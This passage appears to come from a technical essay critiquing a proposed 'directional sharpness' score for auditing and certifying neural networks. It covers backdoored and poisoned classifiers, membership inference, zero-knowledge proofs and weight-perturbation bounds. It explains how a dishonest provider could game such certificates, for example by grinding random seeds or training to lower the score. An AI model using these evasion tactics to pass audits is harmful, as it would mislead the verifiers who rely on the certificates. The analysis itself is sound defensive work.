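The smallest ratios are hard to reconcile with the scores of 1.123 and 5.711. Tan and colleagues trained the sound ResNet-18 in the sharpness-aware poisoning test with SGD. If it scored 5.711, as the SGD-trained VGG-16 did, a ratio of 0.016 means that the poisoned network scored about 357. For the standard deviation of ten natural logarithms to reach 357, squared sharpness divided by loss would have to be at least 10²⁹⁴ times as large on one mini-batch as on another, far beyond what 32-bit arithmetic can represent. If the sound network scored 1.123, the factor would still be about 10⁵⁸.

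The sound ResNet-18 is unlikely to have scored much lower than either VGG-16. If the poisoned network scored 5.711, the sound one scored 0.09, so its ratio of squared sharpness to loss varied by only about 9% between random batches of 16 images. The invented "steady" model in the earlier example varied five times as much. A real classifier could hardly vary so little, since a single hard image changes a batch's loss considerably.

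These tests may instead have used a different statistic, such as the spread of the raw sharpness values, which can differ between two networks by any factor. Tan and colleagues don't mention a change from the default, and for these pairs they publish only the ratios, not the 26 underlying scores, which would show which statistic they used. If they did use another one, the paired tests are evidence for a different score from the one with the high correlations.

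### A simpler check on the same data

Tan and colleagues computed every ratio on the clean training set. In the wrong-label tests, the auditor therefore has the correct label for every image, including those the faulty network learned incorrectly, and can simply count how often the network disagrees with those labels.

In the pair with the 100-image test set, both networks trained for 200 epochs, which is usually long enough for a VGG-16 to memorize almost all its labels. If the faulty network did so, it would get about 5,000 of the 50,000 clean labels wrong, while the sound network would get almost none wrong. Counting these errors requires no gradients. Even on the 160 images of a default probe, the faulty network would make about 16 mistakes, and the chance of it making none would be about one in 20 million.

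The shortcut pair may be just as easy to tell apart. If the faulty network relied on the coloured square in marked images, it got nearly all of those right and needed to classify only 80% of the unmarked ones correctly to reach the 90% accuracy at which training stopped. It would then score about 80% on clean images, which have no squares, compared with 90% for the sound network.

For the first wrong-label pair, stopping training early makes the outcome harder to predict. A network can match 90% of a set of labels that includes wrong ones by learning all the correct labels and ignoring the rest, and so get up to 100% of the clean labels right. Or it can memorize every wrong label and miss some correct ones, which could lower its accuracy on the clean labels to 80%. Tan and colleagues don't report accuracy or loss on the clean training set for any pair, although the probe calculates the loss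 at every step. Without these figures, we can't tell how much information directional sharpness adds to them.

These faults also don't fit the theory very well. The disagreement argument assumes that a faulty model has a low loss on clean data and that its fault is hidden in gradients that cancel. A network that has memorized thousands of wrong labels has a high loss on the correct labels, so its fault is visible in the loss.

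The backdoor pairs are a better test because the faulty and sound networks should have almost the same accuracy on the clean set. Only 500 of CIFAR-10's training images carried the trigger, and the faulty network probably classifies most of the clean versions correctly. The ratio of 0.061 is therefore the most interesting number in the table, but it is hard to explain. The clean set contains no triggers, and a default probe draws on average 1.6 of the 500 affected images, in their clean form. The finding that backdoored images produce scattered gradients does little to explain the ratio, because the probe never uses those images. Repeating this test with, say, twenty networks of each kind would be more informative than adding more kinds of fault.

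Unlike the auditor in these tests, a provider with accidental label errors has no clean copy of the data, or it would have trained on it. It would therefore compute its score on the same wrong labels that the network learned. A network that has memorized those labels fits them well, so the large errors that make it stand out on clean data would mostly disappear. Tan and colleagues assume for certification that the committed dataset is authentic, but an authentic dataset can still contain mistakes. None of their pairs covers this case.

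### Faults that leave generalization unchanged

In the four pairs with 1% to 7.5% wrong labels, the "faulty" network did 0.2% to 0.6% better on the clean test set. If these runs also stopped at 90% training accuracy, the likely reason is that the networks with wrong labels had to train longer to reach it. Their directional sharpness was nevertheless 8 to 13 times as bad. Their test losses might also have been worse, since a network can make the same number of mistakes with more confidence, but Tan and colleagues don't report them.

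The same issue is clearer with backdoors. Ordinary photographs don't contain the attacker's trigger, so a backdoored network can have as small a generalization gap as a sound one, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge. In that case, a perfect measure of the gap would give both networks the same value, for a ratio of 1.

So in these pairs a low ratio counts as a success only if the score responds to something besides generalization. That could still be very useful to a verifier who worries about backdoors, but it needs its own explanation, because the score's high correlation with the generalization gap doesn't make it a better backdoor detector. Nor does success with backdoors show that the score predicts the gap when training goes wrong. The 100-image pair comes closest to testing that prediction, because its faulty network does perform worse on ordinary images (75% compared with 88%). Its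 directional ratio is the weakest of the pairs in the table.

### Recognizing training images

Tan and colleagues intended the single-image version of the score as a way of auditing privacy. If someone can work out which examples were in a model's training set, which is called a membership inference attack, the model leaks information about its data. On the 2,000 images from the earlier test, they compared three ways of telling training images from new ones:

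| Measure | AUC | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.490 | 53.0% |
| Static ASAM sharpness | 0.532 | 53.9% |
| Directional sharpness | 0.556 | 57.0% |

With 2,000 images, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.013. Directional sharpness is clearly better than guessing, but its advantage over static sharpness could be due to chance unless the two measures tend to err on the same images. The accuracies are slightly too high because the best threshold was chosen using the same images on which accuracy was measured.

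All three results are low by the standards of earlier work. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) reports AUCs between 0.65 and 0.80 for five older attacks on two networks trained on CIFAR-10. The loss's AUC of 0.490 is especially odd. If a network got every training image right and a tenth of the new images wrong, and the losses were otherwise alike, the wrong answers alone would give the loss an AUC of 0.55, about the same as directional sharpness achieved. The lower figure suggests that the network tested here had hardly overfitted, which would leave little for any of the measures to detect.

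AUC may also be the wrong measure. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) gives the example of an attack that identifies a few training images with certainty and guesses on the rest. Its AUC is only about 0.51, yet it exposes the people in those images. The paper recommends measuring how many training examples an attack identifies while almost never mistaking a new example for a training one. Tan and colleagues don't report this figure, so their test shows a weak signal on average but doesn't show whether the score exposes any particular person.

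### Providers who know the test

Nobody has yet tested directional sharpness against a provider who trains a model specifically to get a low score. Tan and colleagues describe the sharpness-aware poisoning method as adaptive, but its designers wanted the backdoor to survive retraining and weren't trying to fool this measure. The method produced the lowest ratio in the table, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show what would happen if someone deliberately trained a model to lower the score. Certification is meant for situations where the provider has a reason to do that.

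The omission is common. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the defences they reviewed had been tested against an attacker who knew about the defence. They also found that evaluations relied heavily on CIFAR-10, on poisoning rates of 1% and 5%, and on BadNets, the 2017 backdoor method that Tan and colleagues used for their VGG-16 and ResNet-18 pairs. In Abad and colleagues' own experiments, detectors that caught BadNets missed a newer attack that leaves all the training labels correct. Many defences that worked on small images failed on ImageNet. Tan and colleagues do report how long their method takes, which most papers don't.

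### Why no measure can catch every fault

More testing could show which faults directional sharpness catches, but never that it catches all of them. Tan and colleagues themselves argue that universal detection can be impossible without further assumptions, because an attacker's goal may have no statistical connection to the training data, in which case the model and its data aren't enough to reveal it.

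Reese and colleagues found that networks often develop backdoor-like weaknesses without an attacker, when they learn a shortcut such as linking cows to grass. Suppose that every cow in a training set stands on grass, and that a network has learned to recognize the grass. The network works perfectly if it will only be used on cows on grass, but it is faulty if it will also be used on cows on beaches. The weights, training data and random seed are the same in both cases, so directional sharpness and any other measure computed only from these inputs are the same too. Determining whether the network is faulty also requires information about where it will be used.

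A guarantee is possible for a fault that someone defines in advance. In *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) ask how far an attacker can alter the training images before test accuracy falls by more than a chosen amount. They train a model repeatedly on altered data, record how its weights develop, and fit a second network that separates safe outcomes from unsafe ones. A statistical theorem then gives a limit on the size of the alterations, with a stated confidence and probability of failure. Their threat model covers changes to the images but not to the labels, so it excludes the wrong-label faults that make up at least half of the pairs on VGG-16.

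## Setting a threshold and proving the score without the data

Suppose a company wants to sell a model without revealing its training data. To rely on the model's directional sharpness, a customer must know which scores are good enough and have some assurance that the company calculated its score honestly. Tan and colleagues suggest a calibration procedure for the threshold and a zero-knowledge proof for the score. They use figures for an existing system to estimate how long the proof would take, and did not time one themselves.

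### Auditing and certification

In auditing, whoever checks the model has its training data. A provider might audit its own model before release to catch accidental problems such as overfitting, in which case it has no reason to cheat. An outside auditor may distrust the provider, but it can compute the score from the data in half a second, so it needs no proof.

In certification, the provider won't show the verifier its data, and the verifier assumes the provider may have trained the model in any way it liked. Tan and colleagues describe this setting with two algorithms. Prove takes the model and the training data and produces a proof. Verify takes the model and the proof and either accepts or rejects.

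In this design the verifier has the weights, so it can run the model on any test images it owns and count the mistakes without any cryptography. The score is worth proving only if the verifier has no suitable test data or worries about faults that such data wouldn't reveal. A provider who also wants to hide the weights could prove the score for secret weights, but its customers would then also need evidence that the model they are using is the one in the proof.

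### Choosing a threshold

In symbols, the statement that the provider proves is

directional sharpness(w, D, r) ≤ τ

where w is the model, D the training set, r the random seed and τ the threshold (unrelated to Kendall's τ).

Tan and colleagues don't offer a universal value for τ. They point out that every certificate based on a measure has this problem, because nobody can observe the true generalization gap. Instead, they suggest that the verifier do the following:

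1. Collect a small set of models of known quality for the same family of tasks, such as baseline models trained with SGD and SAM.
2. Choose a τ that separates the good models from the bad ones at an acceptable risk of error.
3. Apply this τ to new models from the same family.

No published work has carried out this procedure, so there is no threshold or error rate to report. The number of faulty models needed for calibration depends on how much risk of passing a faulty model the verifier will accept. Suppose the verifier has n faulty models and sets the threshold τ just below their lowest score. If a new faulty model comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 models, so the chance that it scores lowest and passes is at most 1/(n + 1). A risk of 5% therefore requires 19 faulty models, and a risk of 1% requires 99. The verifier also needs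 sound models to estimate how often the threshold would reject them.

This guarantee no longer holds if the provider designs a fault unlike those in the calibration set. The verifier also needs training data to produce calibration models, and it can't have the provider's. It could use public data for a similar task, but the score depends on the dataset as well as the model, and Tan and colleagues don't say how similar two tasks must be to share a threshold. If the verifier used SGD baselines as the bad examples and SAM baselines as the good ones, the threshold would reject ordinary SGD training.

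### How sampling error blurs the decision

Even a well-chosen threshold gives uncertain decisions, because a score from one short probe can be off by a quarter or more. Suppose that τ is 2. A sound model would score 1.6 if the probe could cover every possible mini-batch, and a faulty one would score 2.5. If the logarithms in the score are independent and normally distributed, the error rates are:

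| Probe | Sound model fails | Faulty model passes |
|---|---|---|
| One probe of 5 steps | 18% | 37% |
| One probe of 10 steps | 12% | 24% |
| Ten probes of 10 steps, squared scores averaged | under 1% | under 1% |

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. With five steps and τ = 1, the faulty model would pass 4% of the time, but the sound one would fail 82% of the time.

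Models whose scores differ by a factor of five, like the SAM and SGD networks described earlier, are easier to tell apart. But other models may score close to the threshold. To judge these reliably, a verifier has to ask for several probes, and each one adds computation to the proof.

### How the proof works

The proof depends on a commitment, a short string that the provider publishes and that fixes the data without revealing it. The provider can't later claim that the same string stands for different data. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, use commitments in this way to prove that a provider trained a set of decision trees correctly on a secret dataset. For directional sharpness, the steps would be:

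1. The provider commits to the training set. It publishes the weights, or commits to them too if they are secret.
2. The two sides fix the seed, the threshold and the settings of the probe.
3. The provider runs the probe and records all the intermediate values, which it keeps secret.
4. The provider computes the statistic. It then constructs a proof that every recorded value follows from the committed data, the weights and the seed, and that the final score is at most τ.
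5. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the weights, the seed and the threshold.

The proof in step 4 requires a circuit, which is a fixed list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers modulo a large prime (or on pairs of such numbers). Tan and colleagues base their plan on Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues introduced in 2024 for proving that a neural network was trained as claimed. For each gradient step, Kaizen uses a method called GKR, which works backwards through the layers of the circuit. The prover starts with a claim about the output, and a random number turns it into a claim about the layer before. This repeats until only a claim about the inputs remains, and the verifier checks that claim against the commitment. Each layer's values define a polynomial, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. A false claim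 about one layer therefore almost certainly leads to a false claim about the layer before it, and so to a failed final check.

Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which don't fit this kind of arithmetic. Melissaris and colleagues add that floating-point results can vary with the hardware and the compiler, so there is no single correct record for a verifier to check. Kaizen instead uses 64-bit fixed-point numbers with 32 bits after the point, so the smallest difference it can represent is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

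This limit can be too coarse for directional sharpness, which squares small numbers. With ρ = 0.05, the squared sharpness falls below the limit when the norm in the sharpness formula is less than about 0.0003. A batch's squared sharpness may then round to zero, and its logarithm depends entirely on the small constant ε in the formula. Mini-batches that a network has fitted almost perfectly are most likely to be affected, and they can contribute a lot to a high score. Melissaris and colleagues found that their fixed-point decision trees stayed within 1% of the ordinary version's accuracy. Tan and colleagues report no such comparison for their score, so a verifier should calibrate the threshold with the same arithmetic that the proof uses.

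Whole numbers modulo a prime also wrap around when they get too large, like a car's odometer. Melissaris and colleagues warn that a dishonest prover can exploit this to make a wrong result look right, unless the circuit checks that the values stay within range.

### What soundness covers

A proof of this kind needs two properties besides zero knowledge. Completeness means a provider with a true statement can always convince the verifier. Knowledge soundness means any provider who convinces the verifier must know a model and dataset that satisfy the statement. Tan and colleagues put the chance of an exception at no more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, assuming the provider has realistic computing power.

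By comparison, the faulty model in the example has a 37% chance of passing a five-step probe. The cryptography makes it almost certain that the arithmetic is correct, so nearly all the remaining risk lies in the sampling error and in the link between the score and generalization, which the proof doesn't cover.

The proof also doesn't cover how the provider trained the model. The statement involves only the final weights and the committed dataset, so it would hold even if the provider had trained on something else. That could be useful if, for example, a group of hospitals licenses a set of scans to a company and signs a commitment to it. If the company trains on a poisoned copy, it still has to prove its score on the original scans. This matches the earlier tests of faulty networks, in which Tan and colleagues computed every score on clean data.

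The hospitals' signature is essential to this example. Tan and colleagues assume that the committed data are authentic, and they exclude attacks in which the provider invents, replaces or alters them. The certificate is worthless without this assumption, because a provider could commit to 50,000 copies of a single labelled image. Every mini-batch would then be the same, the sharpness would hardly change from step to step, and almost any model would get a score close to zero.

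A signature from a trusted source is the simplest way to authenticate data that the verifier can't see. Tan and colleagues also mention proofs about the data, and Melissaris and colleagues suggest using such proofs to show that a dataset comes from approved sources or excludes certain material. But many companies gather and label their own data, so there may be no independent party who can vouch for it. Researchers working on proofs of training often assume that a trusted source can sign the data, but this assumption rules out many of the providers a customer would have most reason to check.

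A zero-knowledge proof doesn't hide what the proven statement itself reveals. The statement "the score is at most 2" reveals very little. Tan and colleagues also suggest that verifiers could use the score directly as a measure of confidence. Each proof would then reveal an exact number that depends on 40 to 160 training examples, and a verifier who suspected which examples those were could use the number to test the guess. Revealing only whether the score meets the threshold is safer if the data are sensitive.

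### Why the seed has to come last

Tan and colleagues specify that the seed is random and public, but not when the two sides draw it. The timing matters because a provider can exploit sampling error.

Suppose the threshold is 2 for the SGD-trained network that scored 5.711. If the network's logarithms follow a normal distribution with that spread, about 2.6% of seeds would give it a five-step score of 2 or less. A provider who can choose the seed would find one after about 39 attempts on average, then construct a valid proof with it. At the published running time of 0.21 seconds per attempt, the search takes eight seconds. With ten steps, it would take about 1,200 attempts, or nine minutes.

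Knowing the seed before training is worse, because the seed determines which images the probe will use. For a five-step probe, the provider would only have to make five ratios nearly equal, and it could adjust millions of weights to do so. In Kaizen, the seed shuffles the positions in the committed dataset and the program takes consecutive blocks, so a provider who knew the seed and was able to reorder the data could also choose the images in each batch.

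The remedy is to fix everything else first. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this order to prove claims about language models. The auditor first chooses a loss function and a range of acceptable values. The trainer commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the texts on which the trainer must prove the model's loss. For directional sharpness, the provider would commit to the weights and the ordered dataset before the seed is chosen. The verifier shouldn't choose the seed alone, since it might want an honest provider to fail. Both sides could contribute to it, or agree in advance on a public source of randomness.

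Many proof systems avoid this exchange by hashing the commitments to get their random challenges. That is safe when a cheat succeeds once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, but not when a bad model passes with one seed in 39. A commitment includes random padding, so the provider could commit to the same data repeatedly, get a new seed each time and publish only the attempt that worked. Withdrawing after an unlucky seed and starting again would have the same effect, so a verifier has to record every commitment and count it as a failure if the provider receives the seed but doesn't deliver a proof.

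In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that models can pass cryptographic audits on data known in advance and fail on fresh data. A late seed solves only part of this problem for directional sharpness. It hides which training images the probe will use, but the provider has all of them and can still train the model to score well across the whole set. Liang and colleagues' auditor, by contrast, can choose texts that the trainer has never seen.

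### What a proof would cost

Tan and colleagues estimate the proving time by counting gradient steps. Let P_B be the time Kaizen takes to prove one SGD step with a mini-batch of size B. A SAM step uses two gradients, so they count it as 2P_B, and a probe of T steps takes about 2T × P_B to prove.

For comparison, they estimate the cost of proving a whole training run with 145 epochs of SGD followed by 5 epochs of SAM. The SAM epochs count double, which makes 155 epochs' worth of SGD steps. With 50,000 images and mini-batches of 16, the total is

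155 × 50,000 / 16 = 484,375 steps

For VGG-11, an image classifier with about ten million weights, Liang and colleagues quote a Kaizen proving time of 882 seconds per step. At that rate, proving all 484,375 steps would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. The five-step probe needs ten gradient proofs with mini-batches of 8, at about 8.9 minutes each, or 88.87 minutes in total. This is about 1/80,000 of the time. Most of the reduction comes from proving 10 steps instead of 484,375, and the rest from the smaller mini-batches.

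The 80,000 figure uses the smallest probe, whereas the tests on faulty models used ten steps and mini-batches of 16 unless stated otherwise. The same formula gives these costs for the default settings:

| Network | Probe with T = 5, B = 8 | Probe with T = 10, B = 16 | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 24 minutes | 64 minutes | 26,016 hours |
| AlexNet | 55 minutes | 2.6 hours | 63,830 hours |
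| VGG-11 | 89 minutes | 4.9 hours | 118,671 hours |

At the default settings, the saving for VGG-11 is about 24,000-fold. The ten combined probes that brought both error rates below 1% in the earlier example would take about 49 hours, still far less than 13 years.

All the figures for directional sharpness are extrapolations. They leave out the circuit for the final statistic, which Tan and colleagues consider small. That seems right, since it involves only five or ten divisions and logarithms. At every step, the probe also computes the norm of a gradient over millions of weights and scales each slope by the size of its weight. An ordinary SGD step does neither, so the assumption that a SAM step requires exactly twice the work of an SGD step is probably a little optimistic. None of the three networks in the table appears in the experiments on generalization or on faulty models, so no network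 has both a tested score and an estimated proof time.

The larger problem with the comparison is that the two proofs establish different things. A proof of training shows that the weights came from running a prescribed algorithm on the committed data. If the data are authentic, this rules out added triggers, altered labels and a provider who promised SAM but used SGD. A proof of a low score provides only indirect evidence about these, which is largely why it takes far less computation.

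### Cheaper and more direct proofs

Full training proofs aren't the only alternative. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proof of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025), Tan, Gascón and colleagues proposed proving that a model is close to the best possible solution, without proving how the provider found it. Melissaris and colleagues list this among the work on logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. The principle is easiest to see for a loss surface shaped like a single bowl whose curvature is at least m in every direction. The distance from the weights w to the lowest point w* then satisfies

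‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / m

so one gradient over the whole dataset is enough to show that the model is near the optimum. Neural networks have loss surfaces with many low points, so the inequality doesn't carry over to them. Even where it does hold, being near the lowest training loss doesn't show that a model generalizes.

Liang and colleagues prove the model's loss on texts that the auditor picked after the commitment, which is closer to what a customer wants to know. If those texts come from the right source, this loss directly estimates performance on new data. Their proof covers only the forward pass, which calculates an output from an input. Directional sharpness needs two gradients at every step, and each gradient also requires a backward pass, which works back through the network to find the slope for each weight.

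They estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for a 512-token text on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds on one with 13 billion. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Checking the proof takes less than half a second. These figures are sums of times measured for separate operations on artificial inputs, so they too are not timings of a complete proof. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but the provider does this only once.

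A single text of 512 tokens is a small sample, so an auditor would want many, which would require more computation. Liang and colleagues also need calibration models to decide which losses are acceptable for a new task. But their method avoids the most uncertain step in Tan and colleagues' approach, inferring generalization from the score.

The speed of these proofs suggests that Kaizen's 2024 figures may be a poor guide to how long it would take to prove directional sharpness now. A gradient typically takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass, and a five-step probe with eight texts per step needs 80 gradients for individual texts. If each forward pass takes 41 seconds to prove, the whole proof would take roughly 2.7 hours for a model with 1.3 billion weights. This assumes that proof time grows in proportion to computation, which nobody has tested for this score. That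 amount of time is at least feasible, and the model is more than a hundred times the size of VGG-11. The evidence that the score is meaningful for language models is much weaker, since it comes from networks with fewer than a million weights.

### Linking the certificate to the model in use

If the weights are secret, a customer also needs to know that each answer came from the certified model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a research prototype that lets a provider commit to a model once and then prove that each response came from it. The researchers suggest that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

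The FlashProve tests used Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main figures. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 graphics processor proves about 110 tokens per second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds to prove. The proof is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. Proving a response takes 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as producing it. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

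| System | What the provider proves | Largest model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step was correct | 10 million weights | 15 minutes |
| Directional sharpness (estimated) | The score is at most τ | 10 million weights | 89 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| zkLLMPoT (estimated) | The loss on one text chosen by an auditor | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |
| FlashProve | A response came from the committed model | 400 billion weights | 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens |

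Infobae reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and works only with models that, like Maverick, activate just part of the network for each token. It hides the weights but not the network's design.

The main proof in *Sable* (2026), a system from the same month, isn't zero-knowledge. *Sable* estimates that using it repeatedly with secret weights would leak them after about 20,000 proofs, and describes it as suitable for auditors of open models. Certifying directional sharpness reverses the usual priorities, since the verifier may have the weights but must never see the training data. A fast proof without zero knowledge would therefore be unsuitable even for an open model.

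In principle, a provider could combine the two kinds of proof by certifying a score for committed weights and then proving that every response came from those weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a follow-up design, fixes the weights when the provider publishes the commitment, before any proof begins. A directional sharpness certificate also needs the weights to be fixed first. Both proofs would have to refer to the same commitment, or the provider would have to prove that two commitments contain the same weights.

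But the scored weights may not be the ones the provider serves. FlashProve's test used a compressed version of Maverick with four bits per weight, and its proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. The probe can't run on weights that coarse, because four bits allow only 16 values and each of the probe's updates changes a weight by a tiny fraction of the gap between neighboring values. The provider would have to prove the score for the original weights and then serve the rounded ones, which make a slightly different model with no proven score.

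## What the score says about small changes to the weights

A model's weights can change in several ways after certification. Quantization rounds the weights, for example rounding Maverick's to four bits, to save memory and computation. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero for the same reason. Fine-tuning on new data shifts the weights after release. Faults in memory chips, some of them caused by attackers, can alter single weights. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao et al., 2020) discusses an attack that edits one layer so that a network mislabels a few chosen images but still classifies the others correctly.

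A low directional sharpness doesn't guarantee that rounding or a small fault will do little harm, even though Tan and colleagues take it as the sign of a flat basin. One of their experiments does suggest that the harm may be small.

### What a guarantee would have to cover

A guarantee about the loss consists of a radius r and a number b such that L(w + ε) − L(w) ≤ b for every weight change ε of size at most r. The smallest b that works is the worst-case sharpness at radius r. A guarantee about predictions means that the network's answer for a given input stays the same under every such change. Both kinds must cover changes that nobody has tried, so searching for damaging ones isn't enough. The 210-second calculation that Tan and colleagues timed finds one bad change, but there may be a worse one nearby.

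The direction of a change matters as much as its size. Suppose a network has 15 million weights between −0.05 and 0.05, with a typical size of 0.01. Four-bit rounding moves each weight to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced values, 0.0067 apart, which changes it by up to 0.0033 and typically by 0.0019. Together, these changes have a norm of about 7.5, which is a fifth of the norm of all the weights and 150 times the length of the probe's uphill move. A network can keep working after such a large change because rounding errors point in no particular direction.

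*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) compares random and deliberately harmful weight changes in networks trained to resist altered images. The random changes had radii of up to half of each layer's norm, while in harmful directions the loss rose quickly at a radius of only 0.5% of the norm. Rescaling one network, as in Dinh and colleagues' objection, changed its largest curvature from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936, depending on the scaling, without affecting its robustness.

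### A low score at any curvature

A low score does not bound how much a small change to the weights can raise the loss, as an example with a single weight shows. If the loss is ½λw², where λ is the curvature, the ratio of squared SAM sharpness to loss is 2ρ²λ at every step, as in the earlier tanh example, so the score is 0 for any curvature. Yet moving w by 0.05 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.00125 if λ is 1 and by 1.25 if λ is 1,000.

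With the default ASAM sharpness, the ratio becomes 2ρ²λw², which changes as the updates move w. If w starts much farther than 0.05 from the minimum, each update multiplies it by about 1 − ηλ. The ten logarithms are then evenly spaced, and their standard deviation is

score ≈ 6.06 × |log |1 − ηλ||

At the default step size, η = 0.0001, this gives:

| Curvature λ | Rise in loss from a move of 0.05 | Score with SAM sharpness | Score with ASAM sharpness |
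|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00125 | 0 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2,800 | 3.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 20,000 | 25 | 0 | about 0 |

Curvature affects the default score through the product ηλ, but the effect is too small and irregular to give a bound. At λ = 1,000 the score is still well below the 1.123 for Tan and colleagues' SAM-trained network. At λ = 20,000 each update moves w to almost the same distance on the other side of the minimum, and the score falls back to about zero.

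The score also depends on the starting point. If w starts at 0.05 with λ = 1,000, the updates soon move it past the minimum and the score is 2.5 instead of 0.64, although the loss surface is the same. If the program uses ASAM's version of the update, the score is 0.67 for any starting point.

A second weight makes the problem worse. Suppose the loss is ½w² + 500u² and the trained model has u = 0. The slope along u is zero there, so the probe never moves u, and the score is 0.0006, the same as for the flat surface with λ = 1. But changing u by 0.05 raises the loss by 1.25. In a real network, a mini-batch gradient is nonzero for almost every weight, but nine updates can move the weights in at most nine independent directions out of millions.

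None of this shows that low-scoring networks are fragile in practice, which is a question for experiments.

### The quantization experiment

Tan and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, one with SAM and one with SGD, and rounded both to four bits:

| Training method | Accuracy before rounding | Accuracy after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| SGD | 91.8% | 89.3% |

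The benign/faulty ratio, with the SGD network counted as faulty, was 0.240 for directional sharpness and 0.812 for static ASAM sharpness. The network that was less harmed by rounding scored better on both measures.

If the accuracies come from the full test set of 10,000 images, rounding caused 60 extra mistakes in the SAM network and 250 in the SGD network. The choice of test images is unlikely to explain a difference that large. But the two networks were trained differently, and directional sharpness also separated the earlier SAM and SGD networks, with a ratio of 0.197, in a comparison that didn't involve rounding. If the score mostly detects SAM training, it would have appeared to work here whatever made the SAM network more resilient.

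The static sharpness ratio is 0.812 for this pair but 1.15 for the earlier pair, which had the same architecture, dataset and optimizers. Static sharpness therefore ranks the two optimizers correctly for one pair and wrongly for the other, so we can conclude little from a single pair.

A more informative test would be to round all the networks from the correlation study and check whether, among those trained with the same optimizer, networks with higher scores lose more accuracy. Repeating this at three, four and six bits would show whether the score is useful only when rounding is severe.

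For quantization, though, a verifier who has both the original and the rounded weights can bound the loss of accuracy without a prediction, by running both networks on the same unlabelled inputs and counting how often they disagree. Accuracy can't fall by more than the rate of disagreement. If the networks disagree on 3% of 10,000 independent inputs from the target distribution, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that rounding lowers accuracy by at most 4.2 percentage points. A guarantee that covers every change within a radius is useful mainly when nobody knows the change in advance, as with hardware faults.

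### Certified radii for single predictions

Weng and colleagues compute such a guarantee for one input at a time. They look for the largest ε for which changing every weight in a layer by up to ε cannot change the network's answer. Finding this ε exactly takes too long for large networks, so they compute a smaller value that is certainly safe.

The effect of small weight changes is easy to bound in the last layer. The network picks the class with the highest output score, and the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Each score is a weighted sum of the signals from the layer before. If every weight in the last layer changes by at most ε, each score changes by at most ε times the sum of the signals' absolute values. The correct class's score may fall by that much while another class's score rises by the same amount. With a margin of 3 and absolute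 values that sum to 20, the predicted class stays the same as long as 2 × 20 × ε is below 3, or ε is below 0.075.

Earlier layers are harder because a change has to pass through rectifiers on its way to the output. Suppose a rectifier's input, y, could lie anywhere from −1 to 3. Weng and colleagues enclose its output between two parallel lines, 0.75y and 0.75(y + 1). This keeps the calculation linear, but the lines are 0.75 apart everywhere, and this gap loosens the bounds on the next layer. The program combines the lines into limits on the final scores, then searches for the largest ε at which those limits guarantee that the correct class scores highest.

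They tested the method on ten-layer networks without convolutions. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they compared the certified radius with the largest weight change in the editing attack mentioned above:

| Edited layer | Certified change per weight | Largest change in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 |

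The attack is about nine times the certified radius at layer 10 and 21,000 times at layer 7. The true limit could be well below the attack's size, since the attack also had to keep the model's predictions for other images unchanged. But from layer 10 to layer 7, the attack shrinks by less than half while the certified radius shrinks 4,000-fold, so most of the radius's drop probably comes from looseness in the bound. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation loosens with each layer, though they also see the pattern as a sign that earlier layers are more vulnerable.

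Rounding errors of up to 0.0033, as in the invented four-bit network, would be within the certified radius at layer 10 but far outside it at layers 7 to 9. The radii were still a useful guide to rounding. When Weng and colleagues limited the rounding in each layer to a radius typical of 100 training images, a rounded eight-layer network's accuracy on SVHN rose by around 10%. Most of their experiments used the median radius, which is too large to guarantee the answers for half of those images.

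*Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) later extended the guarantee from single images to new data. It bounds the chance that some weight change within the radius makes the network misclassify a new example. The bound adds a statistical term to the share of training examples whose margin might not survive the worst such change. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds a network's outputs when the weights in every layer vary within intervals at once. This is harder when a weight's interval includes zero, because the weight's sign determines whether the upper or the lower line applies, and the sign is then unknown.

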